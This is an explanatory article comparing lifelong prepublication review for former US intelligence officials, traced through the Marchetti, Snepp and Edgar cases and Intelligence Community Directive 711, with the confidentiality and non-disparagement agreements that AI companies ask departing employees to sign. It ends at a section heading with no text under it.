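# Lifetime Prepublication Review for Former Officials and Confidentiality Agreements for Departing Technology Employees

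## How governments and companies bind people after they leave

The United States government requires anyone who has had access to its most sensitive secrets to submit certain writings and talks to a government agency before sharing them, so that the agency can remove classified information. This duty, called prepublication review, lasts for life. Technology companies try to control what former staff make public through private contracts, in which employees promise to keep information secret and sometimes never to criticise the company. Former officials have challenged prepublication review in court since the 1970s. The company contracts drew wide attention in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tied such promises to equity that departing staff had already earned.

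Two hypothetical people resign on the same day. One has spent nine years as an analyst at a US intelligence agency and wants to write a memoir. The other has spent four years as a researcher at an AI company and wants to publish an essay arguing that the company releases its models too early.

### What the analyst signed

The analyst's career began with a security clearance, an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm its release could do. *Prepublication review*, a rule for Justice Department staff in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as information classified at one of these three levels that also needs special handling because it comes from particularly sensitive intelligence sources and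 methods. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to SCI.

Everyone with access to classified information must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified information. People with SCI access sign a separate one, which is usually where the duty to submit writings comes from. *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreements* (Rodrigues, 1988), testimony for Congress's audit agency, GAO, reprinted an early version called Form 4193. The signer received access to SCI as consideration (what each side must give for a contract to bind) and in return agreed to submit any material, including fiction, that contained SCI, purported to contain it, or described activities that produced it. The signer had to do this before discussing the material with anyone who lacked SCI access, a group that includes most agents, editors and spouses. The agency had up to 30 working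 days to respond, and the obligations were permanent unless an official released the signer in writing. The current form, number 4414, keeps nearly the same submission clause, judging by the extracts quoted in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (Edgar, Immerman and colleagues, 2019), a lawsuit in which five former officials sought to end the system.

The analyst must submit much more than the agency may cut. A chapter about working on a surveillance programme has to go in because it describes activities that produce SCI. Reviewers can strike a source's name from the chapter, but they have no authority to remove an insult to the agency's director. Justice Department officials wrote in a briefing memo, *President Reagan Signed National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84)* (1984), that reviewers may delete only classified information and that the government must be able to prove in court that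 every deleted word is properly classified. Those officials were defending the programme against its critics, and Edgar and colleagues allege that reviewers often exceed this limit.

Because the analyst has to wait for permission, review works as a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before it happens. American courts are normally hostile to prior restraints, but this one survives in large part because the analyst signed an agreement. *Reform of the Intelligence Community Prepublication Review Process* (Bailey, 2017) recounts that in 1931 officials looked for a legal way to stop Herbert Yardley from publishing a book on the government's code-breaking and concluded that they had none; the government did not yet use non-disclosure agreements. Half a century later, the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States*. A federal appeals court ruled against Edgar and colleagues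 in June 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a summary by the Knight Institute, one of the groups that represented them.

### What the researcher signed

An AI company does not normally ask to read a former researcher's essay before it is published. The researcher signed an NDA on joining, may be asked to sign more documents on leaving, and has to work out alone what these agreements forbid.

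Suppose the essay describes an unpublished method that made training a model much cheaper. The method is very likely a trade secret, meaning information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing it could lead to a lawsuit even if the researcher had never signed anything. Suppose the essay also reports that managers overruled the testing team in March. This is probably not a trade secret, because a competitor gains little from knowing it, but a broadly worded NDA may well cover internal deliberations. Finally, suppose the researcher calls the company's leaders reckless, based entirely on newspaper reports. A promise of secrecy does not cover this criticism, since it reveals nothing, but a non-disparagement clause does, because it is a promise not to criticise a person or organisation, whether or not the criticism reveals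 anything.

The analyst's agreement has no equivalent of that last promise, since Form 4193 did not require anyone to speak well of the CIA. The government can, however, hold a manuscript for months and, according to its critics, abuse its power to redact.

The company's terms get much of their force from the money at stake. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes earned) in instalments over several years. When employees leave, the company may ask them to sign a general release, in which they give up legal claims against the employer and often make other promises, such as non-disparagement. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity when someone refuses to sign or later breaks a promise, that person could lose equity they have already earned, which for an early employee could be most of what they own. They may never find out whether a court would have enforced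 the clause, because testing it means risking the equity.

The government reads the text before publication but may remove only protected information, while the company usually reads nothing but may already have forbidden disclosure, criticism or both. The analyst eventually gets a written answer and can publish the cleared text with some confidence. The researcher gets no written clearance, and can ask a lawyer, ask the company (which has no duty to reply), or publish without knowing whether the company will object.

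Both systems allow protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing that the law shields from retaliation and from contract terms that would forbid them. However, a law that protects a complaint to an inspector general or a regulator may not protect a memoir or a public essay.

### How review spread beyond the CIA

For three decades lifetime review was mostly a CIA practice. Edgar and colleagues trace it to the agency's founding in 1947, when it began requiring employees to sign secrecy agreements. Few former officers wanted to publish, so the CIA handled manuscripts informally. In the 1970s, after the Vietnam War and congressional investigations of intelligence abuses, more of them began to write, often critically. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, set up a Publications Review Board to review current employees' writings, and a year later his successor extended its authority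 to former employees. By 1980 only the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, imposed review on people who had left.

In 1981, William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, introduced Form 4193 for every government employee with SCI access, whatever their agency. This was the decisive step, and it attracted almost no notice. According to the Department of Justice memo, officials had first drafted the form under President Carter as part of a security plan they later abandoned. It was clumsy from the government's point of view because it authorised reviewers to delete SCI but not ordinary Secret or Top Secret information.

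President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84), *Safeguarding National Security Information*, issued by the White House in March 1983, was meant to strengthen this system. It required everyone with access to classified information to sign an NDA, and everyone with SCI access to sign one with a prepublication review clause. Reviewers could now delete SCI "and other classified information". According to GAO (1983), the directive affected about 2.5 million government employees and 1.5 million contractor employees. The review clause applied to far fewer people, with estimates from the time ranging from about 112,000 to 128,000, excluding the CIA and NSA.

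Congress had ignored the form, but it resisted the directive. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 34 for an amendment by Charles Mathias, a Republican, that blocked any new review requirement until April 1984. The next month a majority of the House Government Operations Committee backed a report calling for legislation unless Reagan withdrew the review clause. Six Republicans on the committee dissented in Reagan's favour, but even they suggested replacing the lifetime duty with one that would end a reasonable time after a person left. The Department of Justice memo suggested the same compromise, giving twelve years as an example.

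It is harder to tell from each side's evidence whether the wider programme was needed. The Department of Justice cited the CIA's finding that 241 of the 929 items authors had submitted since 1977 contained classified information, though the people who counted those items also had the power to classify information. Rodrigues reported figures from other agencies that point the other way. Of the 328 unauthorised disclosures they recorded for 1978 to 1982, only 21 came through writings or speeches by current or former employees, and they reported none from former employees' publications for 1986 and 1987. By then a great many of those employees had signed review agreements, so the low numbers could mean either that review was working or that few such disclosures would have happened anyway. GAO did not know how many of the people responsible for the disclosures had signed.

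Reagan suspended the review clause in early 1984 (on 15 February according to Rodrigues, 20 March according to Edgar and colleagues). A House bill to prohibit most review requirements then stalled because it no longer seemed necessary. But Form 4193 was still in force, since the Mathias amendment had not affected it. GAO found that most employees with SCI access had signed it or a similar form before the suspension. Agencies continued to require it. According to Rodrigues, the suspension had "little effect", and the form that replaced 4193 in 1988 kept the duty to submit writings.

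Since then the duty has spread well beyond people with SCI access. Edgar and colleagues allege that every US intelligence agency now imposes lifetime review on at least some former employees, and that the Defense Department imposes it on its entire workforce of 2.9 million, including people who never saw classified material. In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive setting one standard for the intelligence agencies, whose policies had varied widely, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The directive's term for the protected material is *covered intelligence*, meaning classified intelligence and classified intelligence-related information.

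### How many people each arrangement covers

Because the duty lasts for life, the number of people bound by it grows over time. By the end of 1987, about 594,000 federal and contractor employees had signed agreements with lifetime review clauses, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1989), which did not survey the CIA. That was roughly three times the number of people who held SCI access that year, about 185,000.

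For now, the number of people bound can only be estimated from proxies. The ACLU and the Knight Institute, which brought the Edgar lawsuit, speak of "millions", and the ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* includes contractors and interns. This is an advocate's figure, but if the allegation about the Defense Department is right, that department alone would justify it. Some agencies do apply the requirement that broadly. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* lists civilians, military staff, contractors and interns among those who must submit material for life.

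Clearance statistics are a poor substitute for a count of the people still bound, because they cover people who are currently eligible to see secrets and omit most of those who have left. Aftergood's *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (2021) gives 4,243,937 clearance holders for fiscal 2019, about two-thirds of whom had access to classified information. Some 1.3 million held Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs (2022). GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives 5.4 million for October 2022, but that figure includes people eligible for sensitive positions. GAO also checked 28 agency statistics on the size of this population and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete, so none of these totals is likely to be reliable beyond the first digit.

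The figures for private employers are larger and just as uncertain. In a survey of nearly 2,000 people by Penn State University and Lift Our Voices, a group that campaigns against NDAs, about 45% of US workers said they were under one, which would be tens of millions of people (Above the Law, 2025). An older estimate, which Fortune (2020) took from research in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, was nearly 33%. The difference may reflect real growth or only different questions, and workers do not always remember what they signed. Employers once used NDAs mainly to protect trade secrets. Most private employers now use them, increasingly to stop people talking about bad experiences at work, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. None of these figures covers AI companies or non-disparagement clauses separately.

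The table sets out the usual terms on each side. Individual agencies and contracts vary.

| | Government review | Company agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | People who signed for SCI access; at some agencies, all staff and contractors | Employees and contractors who signed an NDA or exit papers |
| What they owe | Submit covered writings and talks before sharing them; never reveal classified information | Keep confidential information secret; under some contracts, never criticise the company |
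| For how long | Life, unless an official grants a written release | Whatever the contract provides, sometimes with no end date; trade-secret law applies while the information stays secret |
| Who decides what may appear | Agency reviewers, subject to challenge in court | The author, at their own risk; a court or arbitrator if the company objects |
| What a breach costs | Clearance and job; a court order against publication; the earnings, through a constructive trust (a court order treating them as held for the government); prosecution for revealing classified information | Damages or a court order; under some contracts, forfeiture of vested equity |

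## Why a former official's promise to submit writings binds for life

An analyst who leaves an intelligence agency at 35 may still have to submit an article for its review at 85, 50 years after losing access to its files. Courts often refuse to enforce a private contract that indefinitely restricts where a former employee may work. They enforce the government's lifetime agreements mainly because of a 1980 Supreme Court decision about a book on the fall of Saigon, in which the majority never explained why the duty to submit writings should last for life.

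### The three agreements

The general NDA for classified information is now Standard Form 312, and the separate one for SCI is Form 4414. CIA officers also sign the agency's own agreement. *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (Niemeyer 2021), the appeals court opinion that rejected the lawsuit, quotes the main terms of all three.

Someone who signs Standard Form 312 promises never to reveal classified information unless the recipient is authorised to receive it or an official has given written permission. Anyone unsure whether a fact is classified must ask first. But the form has no clause about submitting writings for review. Under this agreement alone, a former official can publish a memoir without showing it to anybody, but bears the risk that it contains classified information.

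Form 4414 adds the duty to submit writings about SCI, including anything the signer has reason to believe derives from it. The CIA's agreement is broader and requires officers to submit anything that mentions intelligence data or activities, or that might draw on classified information. The agency's public guide to the process, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, lists book reviews and speeches among the items to submit, but writing about gardening or stamp collecting is exempt.

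None of the three agreements has an end date, so the duty to submit can outlast the duty to keep any particular secret. Once the government declassifies an operation, a former officer may describe it but must still submit any chapter about it for review because the chapter mentions intelligence activities.

Federal law also prescribes some of the wording. Section 2302(b)(13) of title 5 of the US Code bars officials from enforcing an employee NDA that lacks a statement preserving employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, report wrongdoing to an inspector general and use other whistleblower protections. Congress added this requirement in 2012. The following year, the Director of National Intelligence issued a revised Standard Form 312 with new paragraphs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. An early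 edition of the CIA's agreement, by contrast, treated taking a grievance outside the agency as a violation. The required statement only preserves rights that other laws create, and it does not release the analyst from submitting the memoir.

### What reviewers may remove

Victor Marchetti was the first former officer to test these promises in court. He joined the CIA in 1955, became executive assistant to its deputy director, and resigned in 1969, according to the opinion in *United States v. Marchetti*. In 1972 he offered publishers an article about his work, and the government sued to stop him. A federal judge heard the case on 15 May and granted an injunction four days later.

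The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the agreement but set two conditions. The CIA had to act promptly on whatever Marchetti submitted, and it could withhold approval only of classified information that had not already been publicly disclosed. Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth reasoned that Marchetti could have refused to sign and gone without the job, and that the law would probably have implied a promise of secrecy even if he had signed nothing. Haynsworth thought criminal penalties were inadequate because a disclosure could do so much harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law* notes.

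Marchetti then co-wrote a book. The government first demanded 339 deletions, then reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The cut suggests that the reviewers' first list included many deletions they didn't think they could defend.

When the dispute returned to the same court in 1975, Haynsworth weakened the second condition in *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*. A reporter may guess that something is so, he wrote, but it is another matter when a person in a position to know confirms it. A leaked fact can therefore remain off limits to a former official long after everyone else has read about it. That is reasonable for leaks, since a foreign government may doubt a newspaper story until an insider repeats it. It is harder to defend when the earlier source was official. Unredacted (2011),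 the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, describes how the CIA told Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, to remove a fact about a hijacker's passport photograph. The 9/11 Commission had already printed that fact in its report, so it did not need Soufan's confirmation.

### Frank Snepp's two promises

Marchetti had submitted to the injunction. Frank Snepp published first, so the courts had to decide what an author owes for skipping review altogether.

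Snepp signed his first agreement on 16 September 1968, the day he joined the CIA. He promised not to publish anything relating to the agency or to intelligence activities generally, during or after his employment, without specific prior approval. He served two tours in South Vietnam, the second ending in April 1975 as Saigon fell, and afterwards tried and failed to get the agency to hear his complaints about the evacuation. When he resigned in January 1976, he signed a second agreement, promising never to reveal without written consent classified information, or any information about the CIA or intelligence that the agency had not made public. Snepp later argued that the second agreement had released him from submitting manuscripts, but the trial judge read it as confirming that duty.

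Random House published Snepp's book, *Decent Interval*, in November 1977. According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Snepp* (Lewis, 1978), he had led the CIA's director, Admiral Stansfield Turner, to believe that he would submit the manuscript, while negotiating with the publisher on park benches, in restaurants and in a public library. By the time of the lawsuit, he had received about $60,000 in advances, with royalties to follow.

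The book was already on sale, so the government did not try to stop it. Instead, it asked the court to declare that Snepp had broken his contract, to order him to submit his future writings, and to place the profits in a constructive trust. When questioned by Snepp's lawyers, the government conceded that, for the purposes of this lawsuit, it did not claim the book contained classified information or anything about the CIA that the agency had not made public.

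The concession spared the government from proving in open court which passages were secret. It also restricted Snepp's defence, because the judge then stopped his lawyers from exploring whether the book contained anything the government considered classified. As a result, no court ever tested whether *Decent Interval* was free of secrets, and every later ruling assumed that it was.

### Three courts and the $60,000

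Judge Oren Lewis decided the case without a jury because he considered the material facts undisputed. Snepp had raised many defences, including that the agreement was perpetual and that a briefing officer had told him to use his own discretion about what to publish. Lewis rejected them all. He ordered Snepp to submit future manuscripts and imposed a trust on everything the book earned, including any money from film rights.

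In 1979 the Fourth Circuit agreed that Snepp had broken a valid contract and kept the order about future writings, but it removed the trust. The judges held that Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish unclassified information and that his special duty of loyalty extended only to classified material. That left the government with nominal damages, a token sum, though it could also seek punitive damages if it persuaded a jury that Snepp had acted deceitfully.

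In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court restored the constructive trust by six votes to three. Snepp had acknowledged in the first sentence of his 1968 agreement that he was entering a position of trust, and the CIA had given him frequent access to secrets. The majority concluded that he therefore owed the agency a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary, and that this duty included submitting his manuscript for review. In the majority's view, he breached the duty whatever the book contained, because skipping review exposed the secrets in his care to the risk of disclosure.

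The majority also argued that an author may reveal something damaging without realising it, because the agency knows more about what could expose a source. It added that even a harmless text could do damage if its author skipped review, because foreign partners would conclude that the CIA could not control its own people. Turner had testified that several sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services were questioning whether to keep sharing information.

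Turner's evidence supports less than the majority concluded from it. He blamed the loss of sources on a number of incidents, including Snepp's book. The majority called this evidence undisputed, but Snepp had little chance to dispute it because the judge did not let his lawyers ask which other unauthorised books Turner had in mind, or whether any particular source had left because of *Decent Interval*. If those other books revealed secrets, they alone could account for the lost sources.

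In choosing a remedy, the majority reasoned that nobody could measure the damage in money and that a token award would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government might have to reveal in court the secrets it was trying to protect. A constructive trust avoided these problems and took from Snepp only what he had gained from the breach. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought a trial over punitive damages would almost certainly not expose secrets in this case, because the government needed only to show that Snepp had lied about his intentions and that it had relied on the lie, and it could do that without secret evidence.

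### A constitutional ruling in a footnote

Snepp argued mainly that the agreement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority answered in a footnote that he had signed voluntarily and did not claim duress. It added that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees' activities even without an agreement. In the majority's view, the government had a compelling interest in protecting secrets and appearing able to protect them, and the agreement was a "reasonable means" of doing so.

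The Supreme Court reached this result in an unusual way. Snepp had asked it to review the order against him. The government opposed his request but filed a conditional cross-petition, which asked the Court to consider the constructive trust only if it took Snepp's case. The government said its existing remedy appeared sufficient and that the Court should deny the cross-petition if it denied Snepp's petition. The Court granted both petitions and decided them at once, without oral argument or full briefs on the merits. Stevens complained that the majority obviously did not think Snepp's claims worth hearing and had taken the case to give the government something it had said it did not need.

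Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors who filed a brief supporting the Edgar plaintiffs, develop this complaint in Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp*. They note that authors submitted only 148 publications in 1980, and argue that three sentences written for that small system now support a review system that covers millions of people.

Their criticism gives the Supreme Court a reason to reconsider the question, but lower courts must still follow the decision, even though it was reached without argument. The justices had also seen more of Snepp's objections than the footnote suggests. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022), his petition had argued both that the agreement was a prior restraint and that the government could not make such a waiver a condition of employment. The majority rejected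 both claims but gave very little reasoning.

### The comparison with a covenant not to compete

Stevens found no basis in statute, contract or past decisions for taking Snepp's profits. He thought the closest private equivalent to Snepp's promise was a covenant not to compete, in which an employee promises not to work for rivals after leaving. Employers use these covenants partly to protect confidential information. It is hard to prove that an engineer has passed on a secret formula, so the employer bars the engineer from working in a rival's laboratory.

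Courts apply a "rule of reason," which dates to an English case of 1711, because such a promise prevents much more than the wrong it is aimed at. The restriction must be reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, and the public interest must not outweigh that interest. It must also last no longer and cover no larger an area than the employer's protection requires. Snepp's promise had no limit of time or place, which Stevens wrote would make most similar covenants unenforceable. He cited decisions under Virginia, North Carolina and Maryland law in which courts had refused to enforce covenants without such limits.

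The majority dismissed the comparison in another footnote, writing that private law meant to preserve competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director makes to carry out a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods.

A covenant not to compete closes off a job completely, while Snepp's promise required him to wait and perhaps lose some passages. Intelligence secrets can also last much longer than commercial ones. A manufacturing method may be worthless in five years, but a foreign agent the CIA recruits at 30 may need protection for half a century.

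None of this refutes Stevens's argument, because his comparison does not depend on the CIA having competitors. In both cases an employer obtains a broad promise to prevent a narrower wrong that is hard to detect, and a court has to decide whether the breadth is necessary. The director's statutory duty explains why the CIA may ask for the promise, but it does not settle whether the promise should last ten years or sixty. The public also has more at stake here than in most disputes over rival employers, because the writing delayed by review is often about the government.

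The courts could have applied the rule of reason without abolishing review. They could have enforced the duty against a book about Saigon published two years after the evacuation, but not against an essay on an unrelated subject thirty years later. The twelve-year limit that Justice Department officials floated in 1984 would have been a compromise of this kind. The majority avoided the question of duration by setting the private rules aside entirely, so the open-ended wording of the forms still stands.

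Stevens's separate objection to the trust was stronger. A constructive trust is meant to take away gains that come from a wrong. Under the government's concession, reviewers would have had to clear *Decent Interval* exactly as it stood, so Snepp would have earned the same money by obeying. The argument is weak in relying on that concession, which the government made only for that lawsuit. Snepp may also have profited by avoiding delay, but that would justify taking some of his earnings, and hardly all of them.

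Neither of Snepp's contracts mentioned the loss of his profits, as Stevens also pointed out. The CIA later added such a term. In an older edition of its *Secrecy Agreement*, which cites a 1978 executive order, signers assign to the government all royalties from anything they publish in breach. Unredacted found a similar clause in an agreement that a CIA officer signed in 1989.

An AI company could not rely on the majority's answer to Stevens, because it exempted the CIA from the rules for private agreements on the basis of its director's statutory duty, a duty no company has. If the researcher's employer wanted a lifelong promise to submit essays, it would have to defend that promise under ordinary contract law.

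### Edgar v. Haines and the funnel

The five former officials in the Edgar case brought a facial challenge, asking the judges to strike down the rules as written rather than examine what had happened to a particular manuscript. They challenged the policies of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. A victory would have freed everyone covered by those policies, but the officials had the heavy burden of showing that a substantial number of the rules' applications were unconstitutional compared with the legitimate ones.

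The government first argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. The Fourth Circuit disagreed because some of them credibly alleged that the prospect of review had kept them from writing. But the plaintiffs lost on the merits. None claimed to have been forced to sign, and Niemeyer held that by signing they had knowingly waived the right to challenge the submission requirement and its stated conditions. He wrote that this waiver could almost have ended the case. But the plaintiffs also objected that the system was too vague, broad and slow, so he also considered whether it was a reasonable and effective way to protect secrets.

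He compared review to a funnel. A broad range of writing goes in because it might contain classified or sensitive information, and only the material that does contain it comes out for redaction. Reviewers cannot find secrets in a manuscript without reading it, which answers the common complaint that agencies demand to see far more than they may remove.

How much former officials should have to submit is a separate question. ODNI requires its former employees to submit any publication that discusses national security. The Knight First Amendment Institute and ACLU's *Reply to Brief in Opposition for Petitioners*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed with the Supreme Court in May 2022, gives the example of someone who had narrow access in the 1990s to information about China's cybersecurity capabilities and would have to submit an opinion piece arguing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens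 democracy. The Department of Justice had defended the requirement in its April brief, arguing that former officials may reveal secrets without meaning to, for instance by repeating press reports that they know from their work to be true. That concern is fair for an article on Chinese hacking but much less convincing for the one on Ukraine.

The range of information the government can remove has also widened. In Marchetti's case, the Fourth Circuit allowed the government to suppress only information that was classified and not yet public. Niemeyer approved the removal of "classified or otherwise sensitive" information, which at the Defense Department can include unclassified details that might lead a reader to classified ones. This is partly justified because Congress has protected some unclassified facts by statute, including the names of NSA employees. The CIA still keeps the older limit,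 at least on paper. Under the regulation that Niemeyer examined, its reviewers check former employees' work only for classified information.

The plaintiffs also objected that the agencies had no binding deadlines. Niemeyer answered that each agency set itself a target, usually about a month, and that a few slow reviews of books did not show that agencies generally missed their targets. This standard is lenient, given that the Fourth Circuit had made prompt action a condition of enforcing Marchetti's agreement. The leniency follows from the plaintiffs' choice to challenge the whole system, since evidence that might have won a case about one delayed book could not show that the rules were invalid in every case.

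### What a signature gives up

The waiver argument depends on what the employee signed. Someone who signed the CIA's agreement accepted a very broad duty to submit writings. Someone with only a Secret clearance signs Standard Form 312, which contains no such duty, and has to submit writings because an agency policy requires it. One of the five plaintiffs, a former Marine officer, was in that position, but Niemeyer did not distinguish her from the others. He also defended the number of people covered by arguing that even an employee with no clearance might learn something whose publication could expose classified information. That may be a good reason to want review, but the waiver argument does not apply to an employee who signed no agreement.

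The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued, when they asked the Supreme Court to take the case, that agencies set out most of the details of review in policies, which they change from time to time. The Department of Justice itself told the justices that the Defense Department and the NSA had both revised their policies since the plaintiffs sued. It is hard to see how anyone could knowingly waive an objection to a rule that an agency had not yet written. The government's best reply is that the clause the CIA had people sign was already so broad that later policies added little to it, but that reply does not help with Standard Form 312.

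Critics' larger objection to *Snepp* is that it conflicts with the Court's other free speech decisions. Courts normally insist on strict safeguards when officials require people to get permission before speaking. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), which involved a march permit, the Court demanded narrow, objective and definite standards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which involved film censorship, it required procedures that guard against abuse, including prompt decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute and ACLU argue that prepublication review is also a licensing system and would fail both tests. The government answers that Snepp relied on *Shuttlesworth* in his own petition and lost, and that people who volunteer to keep secrets cannot expect the same constitutional protection as unwilling members of the public.

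The critics' other main precedent is *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), in which the Court struck down a ban on payments to federal employees for speeches and articles. The justices held that the government has a heavier burden when it restricts the speech of a large group in advance than when it disciplines one worker. It must show that the harms are real and that the restriction reduces them in a direct and material way, and courts must also weigh the audience's interests. The government points out that the justices cited *Snepp* as an example of a permissible restraint. The citation shows that they did not mean to overrule *Snepp*, but not that lifetime review by four agencies would pass the stricter test. Niemeyer quoted part of that test but mentioned the audience's interests only in passing.

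The government's argument should prevail in a lower court, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but the critics make the stronger case on whether the Court should reconsider. The government urged the justices to wait, partly because ODNI was still working on a common policy that the congressional intelligence committees had requested in 2017. ODNI did not issue the directive until July 2024.

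The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022. The refusal set no precedent and does not mean the justices agreed with Niemeyer, but it left his opinion binding on federal courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA, the Pentagon and the NSA are headquartered. Authors can still sue over how the government handled a particular manuscript, and the government told the justices that this was the proper way to complain. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute and ACLU, such suits are expensive, rarely produce a ruling on the substance, and often become moot before they reach an appeals court.

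## Getting a manuscript through government review

The courts have upheld prepublication review, so an analyst who wants to publish a memoir needs an agency's approval. On 12 July 2024, the Director of National Intelligence signed Intelligence Community Directive 711, which set a common standard for review and gave the agencies 180 days, until 8 January 2025, to write matching policies. At least half of the agencies' earlier policies offered no way to appeal, according to Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*.

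The directive is probably still in force in late 2026. It has no expiry date, and in December 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was telling current and former employees to submit their writing under it. But the DIA evidence is about a year old and comes from a single agency, and a new director could replace the directive without asking Congress.

### Deciding whether to submit

The directive covers everyone who has ever handled covered intelligence through access sponsored by an intelligence agency, including congressional staff and White House officials. It applies to anything they produce in a personal capacity, such as screenplays, résumés and social media posts. They must submit the material for review before showing it to anyone without the right access. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*, which reprints the directive with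 a later memorandum, lists co-authors and even the author's own lawyer among the people without that access.

An author must submit material only if "a fully-informed person" with access to covered intelligence might reasonably think it contains or derives from that intelligence. Many agencies had asked for far more. The FBI, for example, wanted to see all information that current and former staff had acquired or created through their official duties.

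Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, the law professors who had criticised *Snepp*, objected that nobody could apply this test. No author knows every fact that bears on whether a sentence is classified, so an author who took the words literally would have to submit everything. In a reply published by Just Security, writers who usually agree with them interpreted a fully informed person as someone familiar with the intelligence to which they had access, not someone who knows every related fact. These writers urged the director to issue guidance saying so.

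ODNI issued guidance in a memorandum that, judging by its reference number, dates from 2025. The memorandum acknowledges that some people had understood the test to cover all their writing, and rejects that interpretation. Under this guidance, authors should imagine a clearance-holder who has access to the relevant information and knows about intelligence work and classification. If an author thinks a passage is probably unclassified but believes that such a professional could reasonably disagree, the passage must be submitted for review. If the author has a factual basis for believing that a reasonable professional would not consider it classified, it does not need to be submitted.

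Suppose the government has officially acknowledged a surveillance programme on which the analyst worked. The analyst can repeat the acknowledgment in an article without asking anyone. If the article also explains how the programme probably worked, the analyst should submit it for review, even if they consider the explanation harmless, because a former colleague might think the acknowledgment did not cover those details. An opinion piece about the war in Ukraine based entirely on newspaper reports would normally need no review.

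Under the memorandum, authors don't have to submit everything, but part of Goldsmith and Hathaway's objection still holds. The imagined professional has access to "relevant information", which may include files the author never saw, so someone who left government in 2005 has to guess what a person with those files would think today. Submitting is still the safe choice in doubtful cases, and ODNI encourages it.

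The directive does not change anyone's obligations under an existing NDA, so a former CIA officer who promised to submit everything that mentions intelligence activities is still bound by that broader duty. But agencies must let people who signed earlier agreements replace them, on request, with new ones that match the directive. Anyone who expects to write regularly has good reason to ask, and to compare the two agreements before giving up the old one.

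Agencies may also describe the duty more broadly than the directive does. The DIA's public instructions cite the directive but require review of "any materials or products intended for public release." A former employee who reads only those instructions would submit the Ukraine article.

Authors who decide not to submit remain responsible for keeping classified information out of print. If they fail to do so, or have ignored the rules before, an agency may require them to submit everything they write about intelligence from then on.

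### From submission to a single answer

Former employees of an intelligence agency send their manuscripts to the last intelligence agency they worked for, even if the sensitive passages concern another. That agency should have given them a single set of written instructions when they left. It has to acknowledge the manuscript promptly, within five business days at the DIA. The DIA also asks former employees to name their old supervisor and to state in a covering email that the attachment is unclassified. This is an odd thing to ask of someone who is submitting the text because they are unsure, but sending a draft that contains secrets by ordinary email is itself a security breach.

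The agency then decides whether other agencies need to see the manuscript. An analyst's chapter on a joint operation might go to the NSA and the FBI. Each of them replies to the first agency, which sends the author a single consolidated response. This spares the author contradictory letters, but the author has to wait until every agency has replied.

The directive counts business days for short works, but for books it allows 15, 45 and 90 "days" without saying whether these are business or calendar days. The DIA estimates 30 to 90 business days for a manuscript. The table shows the timeline for a book that reaches the agency on Thursday 7 January 2027 if everyone, including the author, uses all the time available. Its business-day counts exclude federal holidays.

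| Step | Time allowed | If book limits mean calendar days | If they mean business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency refers the book to others | 15 days from receipt | 22 January | 29 January |
| Other agencies reply | 45 days from receiving it | 8 March | 5 April |
| Author gets the written response | 90 days from first receipt | 7 April | 17 May |
| Author appeals a refusal | 60 business days | 2 July | 12 August |
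| Agency decides the appeal | 30 business days | 16 August | 24 September |

A review and appeal that both run exactly on schedule therefore take seven to nine months. An author who appeals on the day of the refusal saves almost three months.

An agency faces no penalty for missing these dates. ODNI asks agencies to "strive" to finish on time "to the maximum extent practicable", and the directive states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. If a review is unfinished 30 business days after the agency acknowledged the manuscript, the agency must explain the delay and then send an update every four weeks. Agencies must also record their dates and report them to ODNI each year, and ODNI must oversee an audit of every agency at least once every five years. These records could eventually embarrass a slow agency, but they do not help the author who is waiting. An agency's silence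 never counts as permission to publish, although critics of the system have proposed that it should.

An author who misses the 60-day deadline can lose the right to appeal. The appeals process covers only requests that an agency has denied, so an author cannot appeal if the agency never answers.

### Negotiating the cuts

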